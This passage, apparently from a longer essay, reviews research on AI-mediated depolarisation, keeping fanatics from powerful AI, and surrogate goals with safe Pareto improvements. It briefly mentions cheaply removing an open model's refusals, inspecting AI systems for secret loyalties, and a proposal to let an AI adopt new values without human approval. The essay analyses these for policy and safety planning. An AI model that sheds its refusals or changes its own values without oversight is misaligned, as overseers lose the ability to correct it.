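AI could provide such conversations to millions of people at almost no cost. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) had Americans chat with a bot playing a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, 67 per cent chose a real three-minute conversation with someone from the other party over three minutes of thinking about their own death, compared with 61 per cent of people who had discussed cats and dogs with a bot. Right after the chat, feelings towards the other party were warmer by 0.46 standard deviations. A week later the difference was 0.05, too small to distinguish from chance.

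Changes in opinion seem to last longer than changes in feeling. *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (2025) had people argue either for their own position or for the opposite one. Two to six weeks later, the stated positions of both groups were still changed, but only those who had argued the opposing side still felt less animosity. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) loosely fits this pattern. Its conversations with AI had no lasting effect on feelings towards the parties, but one version had a lasting effect on disagreement over issues. Lira Luttges and colleagues also cite work in which a short exchange with a language model durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories. A programme to reduce fanaticism might therefore do better to challenge fanatics' certainty about facts than to ask them to like their enemies.

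These effects may be short-lived because people get their hostility from families, neighbours and politicians who are still there after the experiment ends. That would also help explain why hatred of Jews seems to have lasted for centuries in the German towns. Westwood similarly thinks lasting change requires political leaders to behave differently and face different incentives, and schools to teach people how to disagree.

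Althaus and colleagues suggest changing electoral rules. Proportional representation might help because a party that calls all its rivals evil will struggle to find coalition partners, but Weimar Germany had proportional representation and the Nazis won power anyway. Althaus and colleagues rate none of their political and social proposals exceptionally highly, though governments and charities already spend so much in this area that making the work slightly more effective could still be valuable.

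### Keeping fanatics away from powerful AI

*f* is the chance that fanatics hold decisive power when competition stops, so people can lower it without changing anyone's mind. Althaus and colleagues think such measures have more leverage than political ones. Guarding a few dozen companies and data centres is a smaller task than persuading 500 million people.

One measure is to control the advanced chips needed to train AI. Governments have restricted uranium since the 1940s, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Another measure is to improve security at AI companies. Althaus and colleagues think these companies could not withstand the most capable state hackers. They also want to keep large data centres out of autocracies, whose governments could seize them.

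Rules against AI-enabled coups would help with fanatics at home. Developers could train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, even on the orders of a company's chief executive or a head of state, and outsiders could inspect the systems for secret loyalties. A rule built into a system doesn't fade in two weeks, as the effect of a friendly conversation does. But whoever controls the training can remove the rule, and researchers have cheaply removed the refusals of an open Chinese model.

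None of these measures has experimental evidence comparable to that from the trials on depolarisation, and they may look better partly because nobody has yet measured how badly they fail. They can also make coordination harder. American chip controls aimed mainly at China may keep AI from dangerous regimes, but they may also heighten the rivalry that makes a treaty difficult. In the illustrative model, with *p* at 50 per cent, the controls would still be worthwhile if they cut *f* by one point and lowered *p* by less than about seven points. With *p* at 10 per cent, that limit falls to about one and a quarter points.

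### Making conflict less harmful

Work on verification raises *p* directly. An inspection method that lets each side check the other's AI systems without learning their secrets would be useful to any pair of rivals, and engineers would only have to invent it once. Its value is hard to estimate because a nearly reliable method may be almost useless to a government that expects its rival to cheat.

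Work on safe Pareto improvements could help even if selection continues. These are changes in how the parties bargain that leave all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. In the simulated war described earlier, for example, neither side changes its demands, so neither loses bargaining power, and they don't have to agree on what would be fair.

Another example is a surrogate goal. Suppose a rival sometimes extorts an AI system that runs a city's hospitals by threatening to cut off their power. The system's designers build a successor that also cares about a set of worthless metal discs, slightly more than it cares about the patients' safety. The rival now does at least as well by threatening the discs, because the successor gives in to that threat as readily as the old system gave in to threats to cut the power. If the successor refuses and the rival carries out its threat,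 the city loses some scrap metal and the patients are safe.

Rivals will join such a scheme only if it doesn't make the other side greedier. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two tests that a party's demands might therefore have to pass. The first, participation independence, requires the party to demand what it would have demanded if its rival had refused to take part. The second, foreknowledge independence, requires it to demand what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse. A system that always demands 60 per cent passes the first test, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50 per cent had it known that no scheme would protect it. Researchers at the Center haven't settled whether the second test is necessary.

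Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues have proved that, under certain assumptions, each party would prefer to join the same scheme. Among other things, the parties must commit at the same time, and each must be able to verify how the other would have behaved under a different commitment. Governments would find these conditions hard to meet because they can't yet inspect each other's AI systems.

Developers could also rule out such schemes by accident. A company might sensibly forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, however much suffering it would prevent. The Center wants developers to allow exceptions for cases like this, and is designing tests of when current models recommend commitments that would block later schemes. It reports that these models mostly reason poorly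 about the subject.

Fanatics would limit the benefits of safe Pareto improvements. Replacing a real war with a simulated one helps both sides only if both want to avoid the destruction. A government that wants its enemies to suffer would lose something it values, and might refuse. Safe Pareto improvements therefore offer less protection against the punishments that Althaus and colleagues fear than against suffering that nobody wants.

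In the model, these schemes raise *E*, and any increase in *E* is multiplied by 1 − *p*. If *p* is 50 per cent, raising *E* by 0.01 adds 0.005. If *p* is 10 per cent, it adds 0.009, which is more than a one-point cut in *f* or a one-point rise in *p* would add. This kind of work should therefore be more attractive to people who believe more strongly in selection.

### Whether effort can stop value erosion

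Assadi doubts that good decisions could prevent value erosion. He formalizes this doubt by measuring the problem's tractability as the probability of erosion if people make no effort to prevent it minus the probability if they do.

Becoming more convinced that competition decides which values last can be a reason to spend less on preventing the erosion of values, because the effort may achieve less. Suppose that if choices matter, erosion has a 20 per cent chance, and a serious effort cuts it to 10. If competition decides nearly everything, erosion has a 90 per cent chance, and the same effort cuts it to 89. Someone who thinks the two theories equally likely puts the overall risk at 55 per cent and expects the effort to cut it by 5.5 points. Someone 90 per cent confident in the second theory puts the risk at 83 per cent but expects the effort to cut it by only 1.9 points.

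The same point limits work on fanaticism, because *f* matters only if something halts competition. MacAskill notes that many people who focus on suffering risks call themselves "clueless" because workable ways to reduce those risks are hard to find. But the estimates can be useful without being precise. Security at AI companies and protection against coups would be valuable on either theory, since they also prevent harm in the next few decades.

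The model can also show how much global tyranny, Assadi's other worry, might reduce the value of the future. A campaign for world government might raise *p* from 50 to 60 per cent but also raise *f* from 5 to 7 per cent, because one central body is easier for fanatics to capture than a dozen governments. The value of the future would then fall from 0.50 to about 0.47. A treaty that raised *p* by the same amount without changing *f* would increase the value to 0.54. The campaign would lose all its benefit if it raised *f* by slightly more than one percentage point.
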